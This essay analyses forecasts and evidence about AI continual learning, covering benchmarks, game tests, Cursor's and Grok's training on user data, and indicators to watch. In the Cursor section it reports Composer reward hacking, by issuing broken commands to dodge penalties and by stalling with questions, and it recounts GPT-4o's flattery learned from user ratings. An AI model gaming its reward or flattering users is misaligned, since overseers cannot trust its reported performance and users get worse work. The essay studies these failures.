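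Such a file could hold the kind of lesson in Dean Ball's example, in which Claude remembered a data problem from an earlier project. Ball saw this as a kind of on-the-job learning that needed no change to the models' design. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, who also expects context to be enough, calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so absorbing that it distracts researchers from more useful work.

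Samuel Hammond argues that the numbers a model stores for its context act like a temporary change to its weights, so reading already resembles a small step of training. He expects attempts at continual learning to turn this temporary state into a small lasting update after each session, then compare the updated model with the old one. Patel proposes something similar, and the two disagree mainly about how much it would add while companies keep releasing smarter models.

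Patel replies with his saxophone argument, which he repeats in the 2026 essay to explain why his version of dreaming has to change the weights.

The experiments support the case for notes when the lesson is a fact. Shenfeld and colleagues' model did about as well when given the right article as it did after the best training. In Gou and colleagues' test, keeping the experience in context beat distilling it by 25 points. But these models had the right record for the exact task. As records pile up, finding the relevant one gets harder, and Hao and colleagues warn that a mismatched one can make the model behave worse. Neither experiment tested a skill that people can't put into words, so they don't refute the saxophone argument. How much that argument matters depends on how much of a job relies on such skills.

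### New kinds of model

Some researchers think that neither longer notes nor better training of existing models will be enough. In Nested Learning, the Google research behind the Hope design, a fast memory might change after every thousand tokens and a slower one after every ten thousand. The fast memory takes in new material, and the slower one protects what the model already knows.

Bing Liu, who said this was no breakthrough, told Transformer that all such methods still rely on people to feed the model neatly packaged data, and on careful arrangements for which parts to update and when. When several learning systems run at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. In his view, human-level learning would require a model to collect its own data from arbitrary experience, work out what problem it is facing and absorb the answer without losing old knowledge.

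*Language Models Need Sleep*, a follow-up to Nested Learning led by Google researchers, acknowledges that the earlier design only postponed forgetting. It adds a "sleep" phase in which the model takes in no new data. The model switches on some unused weights in a slower memory, trains them to reproduce what the faster memory stores, and then clears space in the faster one. The older weights don't change during this step, so the new training can't overwrite them.

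Behrouz and colleagues tested this on two languages the model had never seen, Manchu and Kalamang. A model that relied on its context window did well on each language separately but lost most of its ability when given the two in sequence. With three stages of sleep, the model kept nearly all of that ability. The experiments used models of up to about eight billion parameters, larger than the first Hope models but far smaller than commercial ones.

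This answers part of Liu's criticism. The model forgot much less, but people still chose the languages, prepared the data and set the timetable for sleep. The method also needs spare weights for each new batch of lessons. Google's researchers haven't shown what happens after years of use, when the spare capacity runs low.

Sutton and Javed want to go further, and have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network. The method's main purpose is to keep a network able to learn new things, which is a different problem from remembering old ones. None of the language-model experiments above used it, so his claim is hard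 to check against them.

### What each group of dates depends on

| Forecasts | What they assume | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz and Lambert, 2026 to early 2027; probably Amodei's AI editor, by early 2029 | Text in the context window can carry what a job teaches | Good for facts, missing for skills that are hard to describe |
| *AI 2027*, daily updates from January 2027; Kokotajlo, 50% by the end of 2028 | Practice on repeatable tasks makes up for poor sample efficiency, and AI researchers then find better methods | Practice works where results are checkable; the rest depends on how fast AI automates research |
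| Patel's sketch of the end of 2027 | Models can absorb work sessions into shared weights without losing old skills | Large gains on practised tasks, small gains on new ones, conflicting results on forgetting |
| Patel, 50% by 2032 for any white-collar job | Sample efficiency and self-checking both come close to human levels | Improvement in small experiments, but no public trend to extend |
| Karpathy, about 2035; Sutskever, 2030 to 2045 | The field needs further research advances | Promising small prototypes |

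Douglas's prediction for 2026 could belong in the first row or the third, depending on whether he meant notes or weight updates.

Pooling sessions from millions of users would make Patel's 2027 sketch less dependent on sample efficiency, but it would help much less with self-checking. The company would still have to know which sessions went well. A thumbs up shows only that the user was satisfied, and they may have missed a mistake. Training on millions of users' ratings would therefore teach the model the mistakes people commonly miss as well as good work.

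## Measuring whether models learn from experience

Most AI benchmarks can't detect learning on the job, because they clear the model's memory after every task. If two AI systems each solve 60 of 100 unrelated problems, they get the same score, even if only one of them would have improved along the way had it kept its notes. In the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) asked the audience to imagine starting from scratch with every new thing they did.

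Letting a model keep its memory during an ordinary benchmark wouldn't solve this. Benchmark designers choose mostly unrelated problems, so solving the first 50 hardly helps with the 51st. The score could also rise because the later problems were easier.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in June, has 301 tasks in six sequences. The tasks in a sequence deliberately share a hidden structure that a system can work out from experience but couldn't have learned in training. Two or three specialists reviewed each sequence to check that the work was realistic and that experience ought to help. Conditions also change partway through, so a system has to revise what it has learned.

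| Sequence | Tasks | What a system can learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | How an unfamiliar database names and stores its data | A migration after question 20 |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | More channels become active in two later stages |
| Software fixes | 19 | Where the code is and how to test it | A second project replaces the first |
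| Disease forecasting | 20 | Which traits predict survival from a fictional disease | Each of five studies has its own patients and variable names |
| Poker | 120 | An opponent's fixed habits | The opponent changes four times, and two of them return |
| Sales forecasting | 12 | How fast demand grows for each kind of furniture | The visible store rotates, and irrelevant data columns change |

In the database sequence, a system can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 − (queries ÷ 15), and a wrong one scores 0. For example, one question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. A system that has already learned which table and column to use needs one query and scores 0.93, while a system starting fresh might need three and score 0.80. The migration then adds a column of updated electronics prices but leaves the old column in place, so a query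 that used to be right still returns an answer, but an outdated one.

To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system in two ways. In one, it kept its memory throughout the sequence. In the other, they reset it before each task. The benchmark's main measure of learning compares the two:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

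If a system scores 0.55 with experience and 0.40 without, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement. A system that went from 0.80 to 0.85 would also have a gain of 25%, though its raw improvement is a third as large.

They ran almost every system on each sequence five times with its memory kept, usually shuffling the tasks between changes, but only once with resets. Their published margins of error for each sequence leave out chance variation in that single reset run, so small differences in gain are less certain than they look.

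### Results and errors

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, 25.4%, with the full history of the sequence in its context window and no special memory tool. With a notepad that it updated at every step, the same model gained 18.2%. The most expensive system, ACE, maintains a playbook of lessons. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it gained 8.6% and cost $62.80 for a full run, while the same model with its plain history gained 20.1% for $18.40. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model than Sonnet 4.6, gained only 19.5%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better learner.

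Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for the notepad and ACE but not for Mem0, a system that stores facts and retrieves the ten most relevant. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 20.2%, almost exactly the same as plain history, at the same cost.

The averages also hide large differences between sequences. Applying the formula to the published raw scores gives these gains:

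| Sequence | Sonnet 4.6, full history | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 71% | 75% | 13% |
| Database questions | 25% | 11% | 7% |
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 23% | 0% |
| Software fixes | 23% | 8% | 18% |
| Disease forecasting | 7% | 16% | 13% |
| Poker | 3% | −25% | 0% |
| Average | 25.4% | 18.2% | 8.6% |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the best system's average. The other five sequences average about 16%. In poker, the notepad made results much worse. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the game's basic betting unit) over 120 hands when it had no memory of earlier hands, and 115 when it kept notes on its opponents.

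A system with a high gain can still perform poorly. In disease forecasting, the notepad system had the largest raw gain of all 12 systems but the lowest score, because it started from an even lower score. Asawa and colleagues therefore report gain, score and cost together.

Many of the errors came from giving too much weight to the latest feedback. In one sales run, an agent concluded that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed in New York, so it submitted a flat forecast of about 230 a year. When its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand. Its next forecast grew by about 16% a year and reached 580 by 2040. In his talk, Asawa said that a person would naturally have tried something in between.

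Other systems failed to use lessons they already had. By the 15th disease task, one agent had seen which traits defined each group of patients. But the new study didn't record the traits that defined 28 of the 36 groups, so the agent dismissed those groups as belonging to another study and gave them all the same survival estimate. In the database sequence, systems often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

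These results are already old. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same 12 systems, the newest model dating from April. Its averages differ from the paper's. The best gain on the leaderboard is 24.1%, shared by Sonnet 4.6 with its full history and the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5.4's notepad gain is 15.6%, twice the paper's 7.8%. The raw radio scores are identical in both places, so the difference must come from other sequences or from the averaging. Because the averages can differ this much, a gap of a few points between two systems means little.

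Anthropic published no score on this benchmark for Claude Fable 5, its leading model of June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) doesn't list the test among its capability evaluations. In its launch announcement, Anthropic instead reported that access to saved files improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. That suggests better note-taking, but the ratio alone doesn't show whether the improvement was large or small.

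A test with almost the same name comes from Tencent and Fudan University, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page. The test measures whether a model can apply new information placed in its context, such as the rules of an invented game, not whether it improves from task to task.

### Tests that resemble jobs

*Continual Learning Bench* measures learning in narrow sequences, and other benchmarks come closer to office work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 simulated jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass each one to unlock the next. More than 50 professionals wrote the material, which covers 89 roles and includes 19 simulated applications. Agents can keep notes and skills from one job to the next, but their weights stay frozen.

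The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 28 of the 120 jobs (23.3%). In the other 92, it stalled after passing 1.6 assignments on average. An agent that fails one assignment also loses all the later ones in that job, so the pass rate reflects both learning and basic competence. An agent may fail the third assignment because it forgot a lesson from the first, or because the third is hard. The benchmark also allows an agent to start at the third assignment with the necessary files supplied, and comparing the two agents would help to tell these causes apart.

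Giving agents feedback after a failure and letting them try once more raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This is mainly evidence that they can correct their work when told what's wrong with it. An employer would also want them to avoid the same mistake next time.

AgentCL, which Shu and colleagues released in June 2026, uses controlled sequences of coding, research and language-reasoning tasks. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), it tests an agent's memory and its ability to combine lessons from different tasks. The same paper applies the approach to AI research by having an agent work through a series of machine-learning projects and measuring whether what it kept from earlier projects changes where it starts, what it tries and how well it does. Learning across research projects is closer to the learning that matters in *AI 2027* than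 learning to play poker or sell furniture.

*MetaClaw* (2026) has the longest simulated calendar, with 934 questions spread over 44 workdays. In its main 30-day part, files persist through each day, and the agent sees how its previous answer was judged. The agent gets only 10 to 15 questions a day in this part, far less work than an employee would handle.

### Games, with people for comparison

Games make it easier to compare models with people. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public played them before the launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, the model used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and that it used 51.7% fewer per level on average.

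Astra's score depended heavily on how it kept track of earlier moves. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it also kept its internal reasoning from move to move. This fits the finding in *Continual Learning Bench* that a full record often works better than a summary.

On ARC Prize's *Results* page, the best score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July to 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. Leading models from Google and Anthropic are now above 97%. Because scores can rise this fast, the low scores on *Continual Learning Bench*, which come from models of early 2026, may be weak evidence about current models.

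ARC-AGI-3 shows that models can learn from little experience while that experience is still in their context. But each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and people attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. Mastering such a game is much easier than learning a client's preferences over six months.

Epoch AI's board-game test covers a longer period. Models play the first part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure game that takes an experienced person two to four hours, and try to complete 21 objectives. They usually get ten attempts, of which only the last two count, and can take notes throughout. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found in July that scores stayed roughly flat even over 30 attempts. Agents tried few strategies and kept running out of cards. A guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more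 detailed guide that Epoch AI wrote later helped more.

That conclusion is now partly out of date. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting when it had ten attempts instead of two. Other leading models gained two to three. GPT-6 Astra scored above the median person on average and sometimes matched the best, partly by exploiting a card that bypassed much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had also used this card, and Epoch AI banned it in later tests.

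The human comparison has its own limits. Epoch AI recruited 15 people through the designers' contacts. Some of the recruits already knew the game, and two dropped out. Epoch AI measured people's learning by comparing their first two attempts with their last two, but measured each model's learning by comparing its final attempts with separate runs that had no practice. People knew their first attempts wouldn't count, which could make their improvement look larger.

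Extra practice also helped models little. Epoch AI stopped running 18-attempt tests because models scored about the same as they did with ten attempts, while a person may need dozens of attempts to master the game. An outside audit by Generality Labs found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI declined to prompt the agents to tidy their notes because it wanted to measure whether they would do it unprompted.

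Results from video games are similarly mixed. In August 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra reviewed her predictions for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, which she thought was close to a typical ten-year-old's time.

Cotra thinks the fairest comparison is the computation each player uses. She puts a child's brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a leading model at perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ per token, so a model would need to process 2,500 tokens a second to use as much computation as the child. By that measure, Fable 5 learned FireRed more efficiently than the child. The brain figure is very rough, though. FireRed is also a famous game with many online guides, so some of the model's skill probably came from pretraining.

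Slay the Spire 2 was a harder test, which she chose partly because there was less about it to memorise. She gave a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI would win as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. By August, agents using software built specially for the game had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. She judged this well below what a top player could do after 50 hours. But the agents hadn't had 50 hours of practice, so the result is better evidence of their current skill than of how quickly they learn.

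### What the tests leave out

None of these tests lasts as long as a job. The longest sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* is 120 hands of poker, and Epoch AI capped its human players at 60 hours. Some weaknesses appear only over longer periods, when notes pile up, clients leave and old advice becomes wrong.

The tests also provide little evidence about changes to a model's weights. Asawa and colleagues have so far tested only ways of managing context, though they would accept a system that updates its weights and hope others will submit one. In his talk, Asawa said he was most excited about methods that change the weights. He suspects that researchers are wasting effort by adding continual learning to models that companies never designed for it. If so, low scores for today's systems don't refute a forecast that depends on new training methods.

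The gain formula doesn't measure the benefit of lessons shared between users. Suppose a company trains its model on other customers' sessions, and this raises the score without experience from 0.40 to 0.50 and the score with experience from 0.55 to 0.65. The raw difference is still 0.15, and the normalised gain rises only from 25% to 30%, because there is less room for improvement. Almost all the benefit of sharing lessons appears in the score without experience, where it looks like ordinary model progress. So a company could reach the main-driver milestone while its models' gain on this benchmark barely changed.

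*Continual Learning Bench* also has no published human baseline, although Snorkel AI is helping to collect one for some of the sequences. Without one, we can't tell whether 25% is a poor score. A perfect score isn't realistic in every sequence. To score 100% on the database questions, a system would have to answer all 40 correctly without running any exploratory queries, which even an excellent human analyst couldn't do in an unfamiliar database.

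### A test against a new employee

A more direct test would have a person and an AI start the same job on the same day, such as the video editing job in Patel's forecast. Both would get the same files, tools and instructions, could ask questions, and would get comments on their work from the same manager. After one week, and again after one, three and six months, both would edit the same new recordings, and graders would score the results without knowing who made them.

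Each worker also needs a score without experience. A fresh copy of the model can supply the AI's, but nobody can erase an employee's memory, so a newly hired editor would have to stand in for the human. Suppose the scores after six months look like this, out of 100:

| Worker | Without experience | After six months | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human editor | 40 | 76 | 60% |
| AI editor | 64 | 73 | 25% |

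In this invented example, the AI has learned much less than the person but is only three points behind, because it started with more skill. An employer might still choose the AI if it were much cheaper, but a forecaster who predicted human-like learning would be wrong. Publishing both columns would prevent either side from claiming that the result confirms a different prediction.

Some additions would connect the test to particular forecasts. The company could change its editing software in month four to see how quickly each worker adapts. It could retest the AI with its notes deleted to see how much it had stored in its weights. It could also repeat some general tests to check for forgetting. To see whether lessons from some companies help at others, it could compare two fresh copies at a company neither had worked for, one from the original release and one since trained on other companies'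 sessions.

Comparing one editor with one AI wouldn't be enough, since people differ. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, a study would need about 35 people and 35 AIs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the groups' averages at the usual 5% significance level. If each person worked 1,000 hours at $30 an hour, the rate Epoch AI paid its players, wages would total about $1.05 million. Companies that were hiring anyway would already be paying most of that.

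The length of such a test is a bigger problem than its cost. A six-month test that started with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 would end in January 2027, after OpenAI had replaced the model several times. One solution is to run a second group of AIs that switch to each new model and keep their notes. That would also test Mowshowitz's argument that notes carry over to a better model.

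## Watching AI companies for signs

A model would be replaced before a six-month test against a new employee ended. Companies' behaviour gives quicker evidence, because they have to decide how often to change a model's weights and what to train it on, and some publish what happened. This section starts with Cursor, which has published the most detailed accounts.

### What Tab and Composer learned from users

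Cursor's Tab model learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training signal with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

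which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training on this reward teaches the model to stay silent unless it has at least a one-in-four chance of being right. The reward Cursor actually uses also takes account of the size of the suggestion.

The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can train the next. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million arrive in that time.

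The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changes, whatever the starting rate (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers used to accept 25%, then for every 100 suggestions from the old model, they accepted 25 and rejected 75. The new model makes 79, of which they accept 32%, or about 25, and reject about 54. Users taught Tab when not to make a suggestion, which makes the product much more pleasant but isn't evidence that users can teach a model to do things it couldn't do before.

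A much cruder method can achieve some of the same effect. Jackson and his co-authors mention that in 2022 GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, hid suggestions that a small separate model scored below 15%. That model used 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. More recently, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reported a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new Copilot model. GitHub credits developers' feedback for its improvements, but it released this one as a new model rather than a stream of updates.

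Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is a harder case because it does longer and more varied work. Cursor trains it on live use because simulated coding tasks can copy the computer very accurately but can't copy the person giving the instructions. The gains in Cursor's A/B test were small, and Jackson and colleagues write that the signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of sessions to make progress.

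Composer found two ways to cheat. Cursor originally threw away any session in which the model issued a broken command, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned that there was no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Without a fix, its rate of code editing would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

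Two of Cursor's plans bear on the forecasts. It wants to learn from longer tasks, where users respond less often but judge a finished result. It also wants to adapt Composer to particular organisations, an idea it was still exploring in March 2026. That would be the first step from lessons pooled across users towards an AI that learns how one employer works.

### Grok, with and without weekly learning

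Elon Musk made a bolder claim when his AI company, then called xAI and now SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.20 (also written 4.2) in February 2026. He said the model could learn quickly and would improve every week.

The published changes are modest. According to LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Launched by Elon Musk's xAI*, the second beta made up fewer answers, displayed scientific notation better, and searched for images and showed several at once more reliably. A software team working through bug reports could have made the same changes. Better notation and image display may not have needed any change to the model's weights, and none of the improvements comes with a measurement.

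xAI had described something similar before. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, the company told the public that X's millions of users helped it quickly find where the model's training needed improving, as CBS News reported. In that arrangement users find faults and staff fix them. For Grok 4.1, in November 2025, it ran the model on live traffic for two weeks before the announcement and used the feedback to refine its behaviour. Both are uses of deployment data, but most software companies could say the same of their products.

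SpaceXAI has since gained a much larger source of usage data by buying Cursor. Their first joint model came out in July 2026, and its training data included trillions of tokens recording how developers and agents work with code, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. If usage data already improved models more than anything else did, this model should have been unusually good at programming. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests in SpaceXAI's own comparisons, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it still trailed its rivals' largest and latest models.

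The data also made one of the comparisons unreliable. Cursor had accidentally included an earlier copy of its own code in the training material, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, the company's internal test. Cursor could not tell how large the advantage was, so it left the test out. Any company that trains on its users' work and then tests on similar work runs this risk.

By September, SpaceXAI had released two more versions. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributes the latest one to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Its score on CursorBench 4.0 rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, against 51.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. So the company had promised weekly learning in February and owned one of the best collections of coding sessions in the industry, but it was still getting its big improvements from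 pretraining and artificial tasks. Usage data may have contributed a good deal to both models, but outsiders can't tell without a version trained on everything except that data.

### What the largest labs may train on

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve the right to train on some of what their users type. Anthropic asks consumers for permission, and its terms exclude data from business customers and developers by default. OpenAI can train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out, and by default it doesn't train on business data. Google uses prompts from the free tier of its Gemini developer service to improve its products, but not prompts from the paid tier.

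This matters for Patel's picture, in which models learn how organisations work from inside them. Sessions inside organisations mostly happen on business accounts, whose data the companies have promised not to train on by default. To reach his milestone, a lab would have to change these terms, persuade large customers to opt in, or rely on consumers, individual programmers and its own staff. A change in the default terms for business customers would therefore be an early and easy-to-see sign.

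The terms show what a company may do, but not how much of it the company does. On the European Union's disclosure form, which OpenAI and Anthropic completed for their latest generations of models, companies report whether they trained on their users' interactions, but not how much of the improvement came from those interactions.

A company may also collect data that its settings appear to rule out. In July 2026 the researcher Tinh Dang reported that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, was uploading users' entire code collections even when those users had turned off the option to improve the model. SpaceXAI changed a server setting the same day, and Musk promised to delete the data. The uploads don't show that SpaceXAI trained on the code, but an outsider relying on the setting would have been wrong about what the company was collecting.

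The products still adapt to individuals mainly through notes. *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (Hornstein, November 2026) described First Person Labs, a seven-month-old company that thinks models can become more personal than notes allow. Labels don't help much in telling the methods apart. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, November 2026) reported Microsoft's updates to "continuous improvement" for AI agents, a phrase that could cover better instructions, better notes or new weights.

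### When users teach the wrong lesson

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. It praised bad ideas, agreed with users' doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's explanation was that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings average 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the totals are

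honest = 1 − 0.4w
flattering = 0.7 + 0.1w

and flattery wins once w passes 0.6. Below that, training favours honesty, and a tester would see nothing wrong. Real training has many rewards and no single tipping point, but the same thing can happen when a company adds a plausible new signal to an old one.

OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

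Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users who are trying to get something done will complain, and each complaint works like a bug report. This seems right for Composer, because a programmer soon notices when an agent keeps asking questions and never edits anything. The argument fails when users enjoy the mistake, as with GPT-4o's flattery, which was popular with the people whose ratings were supposed to catch problems.

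Patel's sketch of 2027 depends on a thumbs up at the end of a week's work, so it has the same weakness. Labs can reduce the risk by testing every update thoroughly, but that makes updates slower and more expensive. In the small 2026 survey of safety researchers, one respondent thought this was why labs hadn't adopted continual learning. A company can't know what users will write, so it can't control how the model will change.

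The GPT-4o episode also shows that one of the signs people look for has existed for a while. OpenAI changed the weights of a leading general-purpose model between named releases, on a known date, partly using its users' reactions. But this was one of the occasional updates made by the company's staff, and it made the model worse.

### Why quick releases prove little

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the lab's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models. A pace like that looks like constant learning, perhaps now driven by users.

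Releases can come quickly without help from users. If a lab takes six months to build each model and starts four of them two weeks apart, it will finish all four within six weeks. Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped Artificial Analysis's index in late October, was then open only to selected users, so the general public can't have taught it by using it, although earlier Gemini models could have supplied data. Similarly, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 between 8 July and 21 September, and 4.7 started from a new base model.

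How far a sign should move someone depends on how often it would appear if the forecast were wrong. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that deployment already supplies most of Google's improvement. If it did, the chance of four releases in seven weeks might be 80%. If it didn't, the chance might still be 60%, because competition pushes every lab to release often. The reader's estimate should then rise to

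0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 13%

A published comparison showing that usage data supplied more than half of a model's gain would be far stronger evidence. If companies would publish such a comparison 30% of the time when it was true and 1% of the time when it was false, seeing one should raise the same reader's estimate from 10% to 77%. Silence would lower the estimate only to about 7%, because companies have good reasons to keep such results private. These probabilities are invented, but with any reasonable numbers, publication would change the estimate much more than silence.

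### A table of signs

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, recommends organising indicators around what decision-makers can observe and act on. Finding such indicators is the main difficulty for learning from deployment, so the table has a column for this.

| Sign | Forecast it bears on | What it would do | Could outsiders see it? | What else could explain it |
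|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company gives dates for weight changes between named releases of a general-purpose model | Patel, end of 2027; Douglas, if he meant weights | Weakly confirm | Yes, if the company announces them | Training on laboratory data; changed instructions or serving software, if outsiders only infer the change |
| A company publishes the gain with and without usage data, and the share is above half | Patel | Strongly confirm; a small share would refute | Only if the company publishes | A test close to the training data; no substitute for the missing data |
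| A frozen model with good notes matches an updated one over months of work | Mowshowitz; Douglas, if he meant notes; Patel | Confirm the first two, count against Patel | Yes, if both versions stay on sale | Too short a test; an updated model that had little to learn from |
| Spending on artificial training tasks falls while models keep improving | Patel | Confirm | Barely, through suppliers' revenue and leaks | AI agents making the tasks more cheaply |
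| Companies with more users pull ahead at equal compute | Patel | Confirm; no advantage would count against | Partly, since estimates of compute are rough | Better staff or algorithms; more revenue |
| Business terms change to allow training by default | Patel | Weakly confirm | Yes | Legal tidying; plans that come to nothing |
| A lab updates an internal model's weights every day | *AI 2027*, January 2027 | Confirm the date, but not that deployment matters | Only through a leak or an outside evaluator | None for the updates; the data may be synthetic |
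| Methods that let models adapt their own weights move from demonstrations into products | Douglas; Kokotajlo, end of 2028 | Confirm, if the model is general-purpose | Usually | Note-taking sold under the same name |

The last row comes from *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, published in October 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. It draws on expert interviews, a literature review and a workshop. The full report has eight indicators of progress towards AI that could automate most cognitive work. One is adaptability, which could improve through larger or better-used context windows, or through methods that quickly adapt a model's weights to a particular use. For the second route, the report suggests watching techniques such as Self-Adapting Language Models, in which a model changes its own weights in response to new knowledge or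 examples.

Some of the experts thought this kind of AI would be impossible without continual learning. UK AISI mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough, so the list underrepresents researchers who think a different kind of system is necessary.

In his sketch, Patel imagines an AI that can work beside someone for a full week. In 2025, UK AISI cited a trend measured by METR, in which the length of software task that AI can complete half the time doubles about every seven months. On that trend, it would reach a month by 2030. A working month is about four working weeks, so AI would reach week-long tasks two doublings, or roughly 14 months, earlier, around late 2028. That is about a year after Patel's date, but he means a week of clock time beside a person, which may be easier than a week-long task done alone. Progress since 2024 has also been faster than the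 seven-month trend.

The other indicator is success at work that no program can check. The suggested evidence is a win in a competition with human judges, such as an essay prize. A win would show progress on the kind of work where deployment data ought to help most, but the progress could have come from practice against a good AI judge instead of deployment data.

### How the signs look now

There are dated examples of weight changes, but only in narrow products or as occasional updates. Cursor comes closest. Its owner, SpaceXAI, also makes Grok, so it is an obvious place to look for the first general-purpose model that updates this way.

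Unannounced changes are harder to detect. An outsider could ask a model the same few hundred questions every day and look for a sudden shift in its answers. But companies also change the written instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which can alter its answers a lot. In July 2025, xAI rewrote Grok's instructions to stop it from searching for Musk's opinions before answering. Someone watching only the answers could have mistaken the effect for learning.

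Spending on artificial tasks seems to be rising, which counts against Patel's view. For Grok 4.5, Cursor needed problems that even leading models failed, because the model no longer learned anything from older tasks. Engineers specified each problem and how to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built and refined the practice environment. Cursor writes that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Grok 4.7 then had a longer run of this training.

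This also weakens the sign in the table. If agents make practice tasks a hundred times cheaper, a company could spend less on them and still use many more. Falling spending would be a useful sign only if the number of tasks or their share of training computation also fell.

Having more users hasn't produced a visible advantage yet either. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, far more than Claude. But in a comparison Cursor published in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 1,542 on GDPval, a test of professional tasks from many occupations, against 1,695 for Grok 4.7 and 1,735 for Claude Fable 5.1. GDPval is only one test, Cursor chose which results to show, and the companies have different amounts of computing power. A model also learns much less from a casual chat than from a day of agentic work, so the number of users may be the wrong measure. Hours of professional work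 that a company is allowed to train on would be a fairer one, but nobody publishes that figure.

### The end of 2026

Douglas has a reasonable case for 2026 if he meant that agents would keep useful notes and carry them from one project to the next, since leading products do this. Whether that is satisfying depends on how demanding the customer is. On *Continual Learning Bench*, early-2026 models achieved at most about a quarter of the possible improvement.

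If he meant weights, there are no public signs of it yet. A lab could still announce something in December, and some company will probably soon use the word "continual" in a product launch. Such a launch would count if the weights change because of a customer's work and the updated model keeps its earlier abilities and beats a frozen copy that has good notes. A product that meets only the first condition would be the early, limited version that Patel predicted for 2026, and Douglas would have a hard time calling the problem solved.

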